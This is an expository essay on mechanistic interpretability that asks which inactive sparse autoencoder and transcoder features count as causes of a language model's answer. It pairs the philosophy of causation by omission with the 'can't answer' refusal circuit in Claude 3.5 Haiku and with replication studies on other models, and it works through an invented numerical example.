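# Which inactive sparse dictionary features should be cited as causes of a model's output

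## Sparse features and the causal terms applied to them

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders describe what happens inside a language model by re-expressing its internal numbers as a long list of features, nearly all of which are zero on any given piece of text. Researchers use the few non-zero features to explain why the model produced a particular output. Some of the zeros also matter, because the model would have answered differently if their values had been different, and an explanation that leaves them out is incomplete. But the same can be true of a very large number of zeros that nobody would want to cite. Philosophers who study omissions face a similar problem, and their causal vocabulary applies to networks with little change.

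### What the dictionaries compute

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a vector, a list of thousands of numbers. The model's layers update these vectors in sequence. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one token at a time. The numbers computed inside the model are its activations, and a single activation seldom stands for anything a person could name. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) say in *circuit-tracer*, a paper on software for studying such models, that this is likely because there are many more concepts to represent than neurons, so one neuron responds to several unrelated things.

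A sparse autoencoder rests on the guess that concepts correspond to directions in the space of activations, that there are far more directions than dimensions, and that only a few directions are in use at any moment. It has two parts, an encoder and a decoder. For each feature j the encoder computes one number from the activation vector x:

uⱼ = wⱼ · x + bⱼ

Here wⱼ is a vector of learned weights, bⱼ is a learned constant, and the dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. The result, uⱼ, is the feature's pre-activation. A threshold θⱼ, which training also sets, then determines the feature's value:

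fⱼ = uⱼ if uⱼ > θⱼ, and fⱼ = 0 otherwise

The decoder holds one direction dⱼ for each of the M features. It rebuilds the activation vector by adding up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by that feature's value, plus a constant vector b:

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_M d_M + b

Left to itself, training would make use of as many features as it could, because more features give a closer copy. The training objective therefore charges for them. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, which documents a large set of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 3 models, write the basic objective as a sum of two terms to minimise:

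‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features)

The first term is the squared error of the copy. The second adds a fixed penalty λ for every nonzero feature, whatever its size.

If θⱼ is 2, a pre-activation of 2.1 gives the feature a value of 2.1, while pre-activations of 1.9 and −30 both give it zero. Inactive features all have the value zero, so only their pre-activations show how close each came to the threshold.

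An inactive feature adds nothing to the sum, but the decoder still contains its direction. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) treats a feature as the combination of its encoder weights, which determine when it is active, and its decoder direction, which determines what it then contributes. It makes sense to ask what an inactive feature would have done because anyone with the dictionary can multiply its direction dⱼ by a chosen value and add the result to the sum.

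A transcoder uses the same arithmetic but learns to produce an MLP's output from its input, so its features represent a step of the model's computation and not only a state. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature that takes its input at one layer can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained cross-layer transcoders on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's small production model, and used them to draw attribution graphs, which show how the active features on one prompt raise or lower one another and the output. "Sparse dictionary" covers both sparse autoencoders and transcoders.

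Transcoders are attractive for causal work because, once the researcher freezes the attention patterns and the model's rescaling steps, a feature's pre-activation is a sum of contributions from the input and from earlier features. Some contributions are negative. A feature may therefore be zero because nothing raised its pre-activation, or because it was suppressed, meaning that something raised its pre-activation but an active feature lowered it back below the threshold.

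Some dictionaries have no fixed threshold. In the TopK design, the k features with the largest pre-activations stay active and the rest become zero, so whether a feature is active depends on the other features' pre-activations as well as its own. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ranks the features of all layers together, by each feature's pre-activation times the size of its decoder weights. A feature in layer 3 can therefore be zero because features in layer 16 scored higher.

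### How many features are zero

The largest dictionary that Ameisen and colleagues trained on Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which 235 on average are active on a token. A ten-token prompt therefore has about 2,350 active values and 300 million zeros. Zhuo and colleagues used a smaller dictionary on the open model Qwen3-8B, with 32,768 features in each of 36 layers (about 1.18 million in all) and 360 active per token. Dictionaries that cover a single layer are smaller still. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a collection of sparse autoencoders from the team that makes the Qwen models, offers about 32,000 to 128,000 features per layer, with 50 or 100 active. The last column of the table is calculated from the two before it.

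| Dictionary | Covers | Features | Active per token | Share at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku, all layers | 30 million | 235 | 99.9992% |
| Ameisen and colleagues | an 18-layer research model, all layers | 10 million | 88 | 99.9991% |
| Zhuo and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, all layers | 1.18 million | 360 | 99.97% |
| *Qwen-Scope* | Qwen3-8B, one layer | about 64,000 | 50 or 100 | 99.8–99.9% |

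These shares partly reflect decisions by the people who train the dictionaries. McDougall and colleagues released autoencoders with targets ranging from 10 to 150 active features, a number usually written as L0. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports that an incorrect L0 leads to incorrect features. In its experiments on two small models, performance on a set of probing tasks peaked at an L0 near 200. The activation rule also affects how many features are active, even when the weights are fixed. One dictionary in the comparison by Zhuo and colleagues had a budget of 360 active features per token during training, when features were selected across a whole batch of text, but only 289 were active per token once calibrated thresholds replaced that selection.

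Some features are almost always zero. Zhuo and colleagues count a feature as dead if it has not activated over roughly the last 8.2 million tokens of training. By that measure, 3.2 per cent of their own dictionary was dead, compared with 41.2 per cent (about 486,000 features) of a version with learned thresholds. A dead feature still has a decoder direction, so a researcher can switch it on like any other feature.

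The features also do not capture everything. The Haiku dictionary had a reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent, and the Qwen3-8B dictionary left 27 per cent of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained. Two dictionaries for the same model can contain different features, so the features that are absent can differ too. Any claim that a feature's absence caused an output is therefore relative to a particular dictionary.

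### Interventions and counterfactual dependence

A causal model describes a system as a set of variables, with a rule that determines each variable's value from the values of others. For a language model with a dictionary attached, the variables are the input tokens, the value of each feature at each token, and the output, which researchers usually measure as the score (the logit) or probability of a particular next token. An intervention replaces the rule for one variable with a chosen value and lets everything downstream run as usual. The standard notation for setting feature j to the value v is do(fⱼ = v).

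The software that Hanna and colleagues describe takes an intervention in this form, as a layer, a token position, a feature number and a new value. In one example, the prompt is "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", and the intervention sets feature 3829 in layer 8, at position 3, to 5.0. The software then returns the new scores for the next token.

For active features, the common intervention is do(fⱼ = 0), which removes the feature's contribution. Liu and Deng applied it to 100 features per layer in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. Their method had linked these features to particular tokens, and they tested each feature on the prompt that activates it most. Removing the feature shifted the score of the associated token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer. Removing a comparison feature of matched size, active at the same position, shifted it by 0.02 to 0.13. Nothing else in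 the computation had been changed beforehand, so the shift is the effect of the feature itself.

Setting an inactive feature to zero changes nothing, because its activation is already zero. An intervention must instead switch the feature on, which requires choosing an activation value. Zero is a natural point of comparison for an active feature, but for an inactive one there is only a range of values above its threshold, and a value that is small for one feature may be very large for another. *Qwen-Scope* describes switching on a feature associated with classical Chinese while a model continued a story in modern Chinese, which produced a continuation in a classical literary style.

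The result of an intervention also depends on what the researcher holds fixed. Ameisen and colleagues keep attention patterns at their original values when they change a feature, so their experiments show what would happen if attention did not respond to the change. They also warn that adding a cross-layer feature's direction at every layer risks counting its effect more than once.

An output depends counterfactually on a feature if the output would have been different had the feature's value been different. The philosopher David Lewis built an influential theory of causation on this idea in 1973. *Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) states the theory's simplest condition, which is that an actual event C is a cause of an actual event E if E would not have occurred without C. The condition is meant to be sufficient but not necessary, because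 in cases of pre-emption C causes E even though a backup would have brought about E without it. Networks contain many such backups, and Ameisen and colleagues similarly note that a mechanism can be worth identifying even if the output would have been the same without it, since several mechanisms often work in parallel.

Causal claims come at two levels that are easy to confuse. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) distinguish them in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, using the example of refusal, where a model declines a harmful request. A general claim concerns the effect of an intervention over many prompts, such as whether changing the activations at a certain layer changes the refusal rate. A claim about a single output concerns what would have changed a result that has already happened. For example, if a model complied with a prompt containing a jailbreak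 (wording that gets round the model's safeguards), the claim would be about which change in its activations would have made it refuse. Evidence for the general claim does not settle the particular one, because a feature can raise the refusal rate on average and still have made no difference on that prompt.

Joshi and colleagues think that counterfactual claims about single outputs remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too strong for the narrow claim that changing an inactive feature would have changed the output. A researcher can test this by rerunning the same prompt with the same weights, altering the feature's value and reading off the new scores. Their caution applies more to the step from "this direction would have changed the output" to "the model would have refused had it recognised the danger", because the second statement depends on what the feature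 stands for. The result also depends on whether the rerun uses the model itself or a stand-in. Ameisen and colleagues made the same perturbations in a model and in a transcoder-based stand-in for it. The effects agreed reasonably well one layer on, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

Even if the rerun is sound, it gives only a list of things that would have made a difference. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) notes that causal models of this kind let one compute the effects of interventions but do not specify what counts as a cause in a particular instance. That requires a separate definition, and the best-known family of definitions comes from the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. In the 2015 version, a set of variables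 with certain values is an actual cause if changing those values, possibly while holding some other variables at their actual values, would have prevented the outcome, and if no smaller part of the set would do. This definition treats zero like any other value.

### The gardener and the Queen

In the standard philosophical example, as Bernstein gives it in *Two Problems for Proportionality about Omissions*, a gardener promises to water your house plant while you are out of town but doesn't, and the plant dies. Most people would call the gardener's failure a cause of the death, and the simple test of counterfactual dependence gives the same result, because the plant would have lived if the gardener had watered it. But it would also have lived if the Queen of England had watered it, so the test counts her failure as a cause too, along with the failure of every neighbour and stranger who could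 have done so.

If any omissions are causes, it seems that all of them must be, which Bernstein calls the problem of profligate omissions. This problem raises two questions. The first is whether an absence can be a cause at all, since a failure to water seems to be the lack of an event. Those who say no must explain the plant's death some other way. The second question, which arises only for those who say yes, is which absences count as causes. They need a selection rule that counts the gardener's failure to water as a cause but not the Queen's, because the plant's death depends counterfactually on both.

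Both questions arise when explaining an output with a sparse dictionary. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the companion paper to *Circuit Tracing*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) report a circuit in Haiku where the features for a known person or fact suppress a group of "can't answer" features. The inactivity of those suppressed features looks like the gardener's failure to act. The inactivity of the classical Chinese feature while a model writes ordinary modern prose looks more like the Queen's. The two examples come from different models, but in each case activating the inactive feature would change what the model writes. Ameisen and colleagues describe the practical difficulty as finding the inactive features of interest among tens of millions of inactive ones.

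## How one inactive feature explains an answer, and why thousands more seem to

In March 2025, Anthropic's researchers described a "can't answer" circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where an explanation has to mention inactive features. The model is now old, and researchers have looked for parts of the same mechanism in other models, with mixed results.

### Apologising by default

A model that has only learned to continue text fills gaps with something plausible. When the Anthropic researchers gave Haiku the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without the formatting that marks a conversation, it continued with pickleball. The name was unfamiliar, but text like this usually names a sport next, so naming one was a reasonable guess.

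Fine-tuning, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves as an assistant, discourages such guesses. The researchers asked Haiku again, now in a conversation, which sport Michael Batkin plays and requested a one-word answer. The model apologised and replied that it could not find a definitive record of a sports figure with that name.

The researchers then drew the attribution graph for the first token of the apology. Features related to sport activated other features that promote the name of a sport, but a parallel path promoted the apology more strongly. That path centres on a group of features they labelled "can't answer". In other contexts, these features are active when an assistant questions the premise of a request or says it lacks the information to reply.

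Features that are active on almost any conversation with an assistant have direct positive edges to the "can't answer" features. This suggests that the "can't answer" features are on by default when the model acts as an assistant. A group of "unknown name" features increases their activation further. The "unknown name" features receive input from the tokens of the name and from a generic feature for first names, so they too seem to be on by default whenever a name comes up.

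When asked the same question about Michael Jordan, Haiku answered "Basketball". Features for Jordan increase the activity of a group of "known answer" and "known entity" features, which have negative edges to the "can't answer" features. The researchers found that all the "can't answer" features were either inactive on the Jordan prompt or less active than on the Batkin prompt. So the explanation of the answer cites the absence of some "can't answer" features but only the reduced activity of others.

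The basketball features explain why the model said "Basketball" rather than "Tennis", but not why it answered instead of apologizing. The Batkin prompt also had features promoting the name of a sport, and the model still apologized. The two prompts differ in whether the "can't answer" features are active. The known-name features help produce the answer by suppressing those features, which would otherwise have replaced it with an apology. Philosophers call this pattern double prevention.

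The researchers tested this account by intervening on the features. When they raised the "known answer" features on the Batkin prompt, the "can't answer" features fell and the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they lowered the "known answer" features on the Jordan prompt, the model sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". Those words suggest uncertainty, but they are weaker than the apology the model gave on the Batkin prompt without the intervention.

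The circuit also explains why Haiku, when asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. Asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher who worked on *Circuit Tracing*, it apologised. None of the "known answer" features were active on the Batson prompt, and when the researchers switched them on, the model invented an answer. The effect grew as they activated the features more strongly.

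On the Karpathy prompt, several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features were already active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers lowered them substantially, the "can't answer" and "unknown name" features became more active, and eventually the model refused. The model probably hallucinated because the name was familiar enough to suppress the apology, even though the model could not recall a paper. Ameisen and colleagues write that explaining the hallucination requires finding out what kept the "can't answer" features inactive.

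Some results did not fit this explanation. Switching on the "unknown name" features in the Jordan prompt did not make the model refuse, although the graph for the Batkin prompt shows them raising the "can't answer" features. The interventions also had to be strong, relative to the features' values on the original prompts, to have interesting effects. The researchers concluded that they had probably found only part of the mechanism.

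In their experiments, Ameisen and colleagues often set a feature to the negative of its original value, which it could never have in normal operation. If the output changes only under an intervention that strong, the feature's direction affects the output, but its ordinary value may have contributed little.

### Tests in other models

The Haiku study followed earlier work on smaller open models. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked Google's Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They treated a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then compared how often each feature in a published set of sparse autoencoders was active on known and unknown names. Some features were active almost only on known names or almost only on unknown ones, whatever the type of entity.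 The best unknown-entity feature in the 2-billion-parameter model was active on "Wilson Brown" (an invented player) and on the film title "20 Angry Men", but not on LeBron James or "12 Angry Men".

Ferrando and colleagues next added this feature's direction to the chat model's activations while it answered 100 questions about unknown entities, and refusals rose to almost 100 per cent. Adding it also made the model refuse a question about a well-known basketball player. When they instead altered the weights so that no part of the model could write in that direction, refusals fell sharply. The effects were similar but weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B. The autoencoders were trained on the base model, before it was fine-tuned as an assistant, so fine-tuning may have reused an existing distinction between familiar and unfamiliar names. But the added vector was about twice as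 long as the model's whole activation vector at that layer, which is again a very strong intervention.

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested the same Gemma features at values that occur naturally. They paired a question about a known entity with a matched question about an unknown one and recorded the unknown-entity feature's value on each. They then set the feature, in the run on the known entity, to the value it had for the unknown one, and measured how often the model now declined to answer. The score is a fraction:

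(rate of declining after the change − rate before) / (natural difference between the two kinds of question)

Suppose a model declines 80 per cent of questions about unknown entities and 10 per cent of questions about known ones. The natural difference is 70 points. If setting the feature to its natural value raises the rate for known entities from 10 to 17 per cent, the score is 7/70, or 0.1.

Che and Li reproduced both the separation between known and unknown names and the strong effect of large interventions. But setting the feature to values within its natural range barely changed how often the model declined, and the paired test transferred only a small fraction of the natural difference. The known-entity feature did little better. When a prompt used an entity's rare alias, setting this feature to its value for the common name did not improve accuracy the way using the common name did.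 A refusal direction they fitted separately did change behaviour at natural values, so the method could detect effects.

This agrees with the odd result from the Jordan prompt. The Gemma feature responds to unfamiliar names at the last token of the name, so it resembles Haiku's "unknown name" features more than its "can't answer" features, and switching on the "unknown name" features had not made Haiku refuse either. Che and Li's result therefore counts against the idea that single features for unfamiliar names trigger refusal. It leaves open whether the "can't answer" features, which represent refusal more directly, would have a large effect at natural values. The Haiku researchers also changed groups of related features together, while Che and Li changed one Gemma feature at a time.

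A direction that doesn't come from a dictionary can behave differently. Che and Li also took the difference between a model's average activations on known and unknown names. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding the unknown-name value of this direction to prompts about known names had a strong effect, while removing it from prompts about unknown names had a weak one. In Gemma 2 2B, removal had the stronger effect and addition a weak one. So switching a representation on can give a different result from switching it off. This is a problem for testing absences as causes, because an inactive feature can only be switched on.

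Not every model refuses by default. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, tested twelve models from four families on real and invented Polish names. Activations separated the two kinds of name in every family, but only one model, Google's Gemma-4-12B, spontaneously declined to answer. In that model, adding or subtracting a familiarity direction at one layer moved the refusal rate from 24 to 100 per cent for well-known entities and from 73 per cent to zero for unknown ones. Without any intervention, Gemma refused seven of 42 questions about well-known athletes, mostly about athletes whose names its activations marked as less familiar. Brzezinka concludes that a model's representation of familiarity is separate from the policy that turns it into a refusal.

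*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a similar contrast. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, its Llama model refused 62.9 per cent of the time and its Qwen model 1.7 per cent. A model that rarely refuses might answer whether or not it recognises a name. In that case, an inactive "can't answer" feature would explain an answer from Haiku but not the same answer from Qwen, even if both models' dictionaries contained such a feature.

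Other groups have re-implemented attribution graphs. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, a group from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode, report in a joint post that graphs for open models such as Gemma-2-2B reproduce many of the original findings. Their examples include two-step factual recall, reading ambiguous clauses, and features that track the letters in a word. They also note that some graphs contain so many error nodes (parts of the computation the dictionary fails to capture) that nobody can trace the circuit. These replications support the method more than the particular circuit in Haiku.

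### Why the graph leaves out inactive features

An attribution graph contains only active features, and the reason is in the formula for its edges. Ameisen and colleagues define the edge from a source feature s to a target t as

edge = aₛ × w

where aₛ is the value of the source feature and w is the amount by which the target's pre-activation changes for each unit of the source. The target can also be the score of an output token. With attention patterns and rescaling steps frozen, a feature's pre-activation is the sum of its incoming edges.

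If the source is inactive, aₛ is zero, so the edge is zero whatever the value of w. Suppose an inactive feature has a weight of −1 on the score of an answer. Its edge to the answer is 0 × (−1) = 0. If a researcher switches the feature on to a value c, the direct effect is c × w, so with c = 6 the score falls by 6. An attribution graph records the zero edge but not the effect of switching the feature on. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the same formula on a Gemma model that takes images as well as text, and its graphs also include only the active features, the tokens and the outputs.

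Calculating the effects that inactive features would have takes little compute. Working backwards from the output's score gives its sensitivity to every direction at every layer and position. Multiplying that sensitivity by the decoder directions gives w for the whole dictionary, without switching on features one at a time. The calculation misses indirect effects, such as a newly active feature pushing another over its threshold, and anything that depends on attention. Ferrando and colleagues found that unknown-entity directions reduce attention to the entity's name in later parts of the model, so part of their effect would not appear in w. Even so, the calculation gives a number for each of the tens of millions of features, and almost none of those numbers will be exactly zero.

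The difficulty is choosing among the inactive features. Researchers who already suspect a feature can add it to the graph by hand, but they then lose one of the method's main advantages, that it needs no hypothesis in advance. Ameisen and colleagues suggest focusing on features that could, in some sense, have been active. They found the "can't answer" features by comparing pairs of prompts with known and unknown names, and they also propose looking for features that are "one ablation away" from being active.

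### An invented example

In an invented example, an assistant is asked about a famous person and can either answer or apologise. The gap is the score of the answer minus the score of the apology, so the model answers when the gap is positive and apologises when it is negative. On this prompt the gap is 3.

Feature K, which responds to known names, is active with a value of 4. Feature A is a "can't answer" feature. Without K, its pre-activation would be 6, but K lowers it by 1.5 for every unit of K:

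6 − (1.5 × 4) = 0

All features have a threshold of 1, so A is inactive. K has no effect on the gap except through A.

Three other features are also inactive. H responds to harmful requests, P to requests for private data, and G to bridges. Switching a feature on means setting it to its normal active value, which makes the gap 3 plus that value times the feature's effect per unit.

| Feature | Pre-activation | Value when on | Effect on the gap per unit | Gap when on | Output |
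|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (can't answer) | 0 | 6 | −1 | −3 | apology |
| H (harmful request) | −5 | 6 | −1 | −3 | apology |
| P (private data) | −8 | 6 | −0.8 | −1.8 | apology |
| G (bridges) | −9 | 8 | −0.1 | 2.2 | answer |

Switching on A, H or P turns the answer into an apology. Switching on G does not, but it changes the probabilities. If the answer and the apology are the only two options, the probability of answering is 1/(1 + e^(−gap)), which is 95 per cent at a gap of 3 and 90 per cent at a gap of 2.2. The probability is 5 per cent with A or H on and 14 per cent with P on.

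Feature H has a real counterpart in Haiku, which refused to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, a mixture that makes a toxic gas. The Anthropic researchers traced the refusal to features for harmful requests. These features promote "I", which is also the first word of the apology about Michael Batkin. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compared the two kinds of refusal on 213 sets of closely matched prompts and found that features specific to each kind emerge sharply in a model's final layers. So a dictionary could plausibly contain separate features, like A and H, that lead to much the same words.

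The example also reproduces the pattern of the Karpathy prompt, in which a name is somewhat familiar. If K falls from 4 to 3, A's pre-activation rises to 1.5, which is over the threshold, so A becomes active. The gap is still positive, at 1.5, and the model still answers. At K = 1, A is 4.5, the gap is −1.5 and the model apologises. At K = 0, the gap is −3. Lowering K thus brings A back gradually, but the output changes only once A passes 3.

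An attribution graph for the original prompt would not show this. Even if a researcher added A to the graph by hand, the edge from K to A would be 4 × (−1.5) = −6, and the edge from A to the gap would be 0 × (−1) = 0. Ameisen and colleagues measure influence along a path by rescaling the edge sizes so that the inputs to each node add up to 1, then multiplying those on the path, so any path with a zero edge has zero strength. The graph would therefore show no influence from K on the answer, although removing K lowers the gap by 6 and changes the output.

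Some of the rules that try to separate A from the other features depend on how often each feature is active. Suppose that K is active on 40 per cent of all prompts to the assistant. A is active on 60 per cent of prompts overall but on only 2 per cent of those where K is active, so it is active on nearly 99 per cent of those where K is inactive. H is active on 2 per cent of prompts, P on 1 per cent and G on 0.01 per cent.

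These frequencies help explain why researchers cannot avoid the problem by studying connections between features in general instead of on one prompt. Leaving attention aside, a dictionary gives a fixed weight between any two features, which measures how strongly one would affect the other on any input. Ameisen and colleagues found that many of these weights are misleading. Because all the features write to and read from the same activation vector, two features that are never active together can still have a large weight between them, which they call interference. In their 18-layer research model, many of the largest weights for a feature that promotes the names of games connected it to features with no clear relation to games.

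Their remedy is to multiply each weight by a factor that depends on how often, and how strongly, the two features are active together:

adjusted weight = weight × (average of aₛ × aₜ) / (average of aₜ)

The raw weight between K and A is −1.5. Suppose A is 6 whenever K is off, and that both are active on 0.8 per cent of prompts, where K is 3 and A is 1.5. The average of their product is then 0.036, and the average value of A is about 3.56. The adjusted weight is −1.5 × 0.036/3.56, or about −0.015, a hundredth of the original. K and A are seldom active together because K suppresses A, so the adjustment almost deletes the connection that explains the answer. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that methods which rely on features being active together will miss cases where one feature consistently prevents another from activating.

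### How many absences pass the test

The same calculation applies to every inactive feature in a dictionary. Write g for the current gap, wⱼ for the effect of feature j on the gap per unit, and c for the value at which the researcher switches it on. Ignoring indirect effects, the new gap is g + c × wⱼ. The model apologises instead of answering if

c × wⱼ < −g

If wⱼ is negative, any c greater than g/|wⱼ| satisfies this condition. In the example, that threshold is 3 for A and H, 3.75 for P, and 30 for G. A value of 30 is nearly four times G's normal value of 8, but a researcher who sets G to 31 will get an apology in response to a question that has nothing to do with bridges.

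The number of features that count as causes therefore depends on which values of c the test allows. With no limit on c, every feature with a negative weight counts. If negative and positive weights were equally common, that would be about 15 million features in the largest Haiku dictionary. If any change in the probability of the answer is enough, features with positive weights count too, and the total is close to the full 30 million.

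Limiting c to a feature's normal values reduces the number, since it rules out G, but how far the number falls has to be measured. The dictionary is so large that if just one feature in 10,000 had an effect as large as P's, 3,000 absences would each be enough to explain why the model answered. A researcher can also switch a feature on at any token of the prompt, so with ten tokens there are up to 30,000 combinations of feature and position.

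Active features don't cause a comparable difficulty. The test sets each one to zero, so the researcher has no value to choose. Only about 235 are active on a typical token, so the list of those that make a difference can't be longer than that. The list of inactive features that make a difference is limited only by the size of the dictionary.

The list grows longer still if we compare the answer with outputs other than the example's apology, because the model could have said thousands of other things. "Basketball" also depends on the inactivity of features that would have made the model say "Football", reply in French or start a poem. Ameisen and colleagues found that several features can promote the same word. They wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them, so each feature for "during" must cover only some of its uses. They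 also found that features become more specific as the dictionary grows. A larger dictionary can therefore turn one absence, such as the absence of anything promoting "during", into many.

Combinations of features add more causes, because Halpern's 2015 version of the Halpern-Pearl definition allows several features to be a cause jointly if no smaller part of the set would do. Suppose the dictionary has 1,000 inactive features with the same numbers as G, so that switching on each one lowers the gap by 0.8. Switching on three lowers the gap to 0.6 and the model still answers, but switching on a fourth lowers it to −0.2 and the model apologises. Any four of these features are then jointly a cause of the answer, and there are about 41 billion ways to choose four from 1,000. Thus even features that concern something as remote as bridges, and that make no difference to the output individually,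 become parts of causes when the definition treats a zero like any other value.

Nearly everyone who looked at the example would cite A, since the model answered the question about a famous person partly because K suppressed the apology. Few would say that it answered because the question was not a harmful request, though that is also true counterfactually. The test cannot justify this difference, because A and H have the same value now, the same value when on and the same effect per unit, and switching on either one gives a gap of −3. The features do differ in their pre-activations, in what keeps them inactive and in how often they are active on other prompts, but the test uses none of these.

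## Counting every such feature as a cause, or none

Two philosophical views need no selection rule to determine what causes what. David Lewis defended the permissive view, on which every absence the output depends on is a cause, so the thousands of inactive features that pass the test are all causes. Helen Beebee and Phil Dowe have defended versions of the restrictive view, on which no absence is a cause.

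### Every absence that makes a difference

Lewis (2004), in *Causation as Influence*, admits that if absences cause anything, they cause far more than anyone would want to mention. He counts the absence of nerve gas in the air as a cause of our survival, just as the absence of food is a cause of hunger, because the pattern of dependence is the same.

According to Lewis, people who deny that absences are causes must explain why we sometimes say that they are, and people who accept them must explain why we sometimes refuse to say so, even when the effect depends on the absence. He thinks the second task is much easier, because there are many ordinary reasons for not saying something true. It may be irrelevant to the conversation, it may suggest something false, or everyone may already know it. He takes this idea from the philosopher Paul Grice, who studied how speakers convey more than their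 words mean. Saying that your plant died because the Queen didn't water it suggests that she was supposed to. On the permissive view, the statement is true and only the suggestion is false.

In the invented example, A, H and P are therefore all causes of the answer, because switching on any one of them produces an apology. An analyst who reports only A has chosen the cause that suits the question. A is relevant to someone asking why the model didn't plead ignorance, and H might be relevant to someone checking the model's safeguards.

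Lewis's own test is broader than the simple counterfactual one. He asks whether changing the cause in various ways, none too far from what actually happened, would have changed whether, when or how the effect happened. This kind of influence comes in degrees, but it barely separates the absences here, because A and H have equal effects and P's is only slightly smaller.

Whether G, the bridge feature, is a cause depends on whether a value of 31 is "too far" from its normal one. Lewis leaves the limit vague because he thinks our ordinary judgments are vague in the same place. Even if 31 is too far, G could still count as a cause if the model picks its output at random according to the probabilities. Lewis's rough test for chancy events is whether the cause made the effect more probable, and G's inactivity made the answer slightly more probable.

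### Leaving a cause out and denying it

*Holes, Absence Causation and the Problem of Profligacy* (2025) objects that Lewis explains only why we don't mention irrelevant absences, not why we deny that they are causes. When asked whether the Dalai Lama's failure to water a plant caused its death, people typically say that it didn't. Beebee (2004) makes a similar point about a neighbour's orchids, which would have survived if a cow had wandered into the house and flicked a glass of water over them with its tail. She doubts that most people would accept the cow's absence as a cause of their death. She presents this as a claim about what people would say, and knows of no evidence against it.

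The same goes for language models. If someone suggested that Haiku named basketball because its features for dangerous chemicals were inactive, most researchers would probably disagree, rather than consider the claim true but trivial.

A defender of the permissive view can reply that people often reject a true statement because it suggests something false. Lewis discusses someone who scoffs at the idea that your birth was a cause of your death. He imagines a world where your death would be a disaster for the god Apollo, who orders an underling to prevent it. The underling tries to prevent your birth but fails. Apollo could then fairly complain that your birth caused your death. Since everything on earth is the same in that world as in ours, Lewis concludes that your birth causes your death here too, although we have no reason to say so.

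We can tell a similar story about feature P. Suppose a company had decided that its assistant should treat questions about this famous person as requests for private data, but the update never reached the model. The company's engineers would say that the model answered because P was inactive. The weights and activations are the same as in the original example, so if P's inactivity is a cause in the story, it should be a cause in the original too.

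This argument assumes that what caused the answer depends only on what happened inside the model. People who think causes depend partly on what was supposed to happen will reject that assumption, and for them the company's decision does matter. If we accept the assumption, the reply succeeds, but people's confident denials are then poor evidence about causes. That makes it harder to rely on their equally confident judgment that A is a cause.

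### What an inactive feature is

Lewis holds that an absence is nothing. If a fridge has no beer, it is false that the fridge contains beer, but there is no extra item in it called an absence of beer. We can still ask what would have happened if the fridge had contained beer, and that is enough for counterfactual dependence. Lewis accepts the odd consequence that causation is sometimes not a relation, since a relation needs two things to connect.

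One could try to avoid this consequence by defining causation separately for events and absences. Lewis considered this in *Void and Object*, a companion paper, as the blog post *What's wrong with canberra-planning causation?* explains. An absence would cause an event if the event would not have occurred had the absent thing been present, and other clauses would cover the remaining cases. Lewis objected that this produced a miscellaneous list with nothing to unite it. The post replies that the list has only five items, which fit together quite naturally.

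In *The Metaphysics of Omissions*, Bernstein describes three other accounts of what an omission is. It could be something that did happen, such as the gardener painting a fence instead of watering the plant. It could be a negative fact or property, such as the gardener's having failed to water the plant. Or it could be a merely possible event, such as the watering that never took place.

The idea that an omission is something that did happen seems to suit sparse dictionaries well. A's pre-activation of 0 is computed from the model's actual activations, and A is inactive because 0 is below its threshold of 1. Botterill and Lavelle argue similarly in *The Absent Relata Problem* that talk of absences refers loosely to actual states of affairs. *Omissions and Preventions as Cases of Genuine Causation* (2005) also treats claims about omissions as claims about actual events, described in terms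 of what might have happened instead.

Bernstein objects that her typing is also a failure to score a goal and a failure to cook a nine-course meal. If each failure is identical to the typing, they are all identical to one another. Similarly, inactive features that read the same activation vector are all inactive because of that vector. If A's absence is identical to that vector, so is H's, and we can't say that one caused the answer but the other didn't.

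Lewis at least distinguishes the two absences. He counts absences as distinct when the statements reporting them are logically independent, and "A is inactive" doesn't imply "H is inactive". But he still treats both as causes of the same kind, and none of these accounts gives a reason to cite A and leave out H.

### Explaining without causing

Beebee thinks of causation as a network of events linked by causal relations. If Jones fails to close the fire doors and a building burns down, she thinks the network contains no event of his failing, so his failure didn't cause the fire. Lewis thought that stating such a view was enough to refute it.

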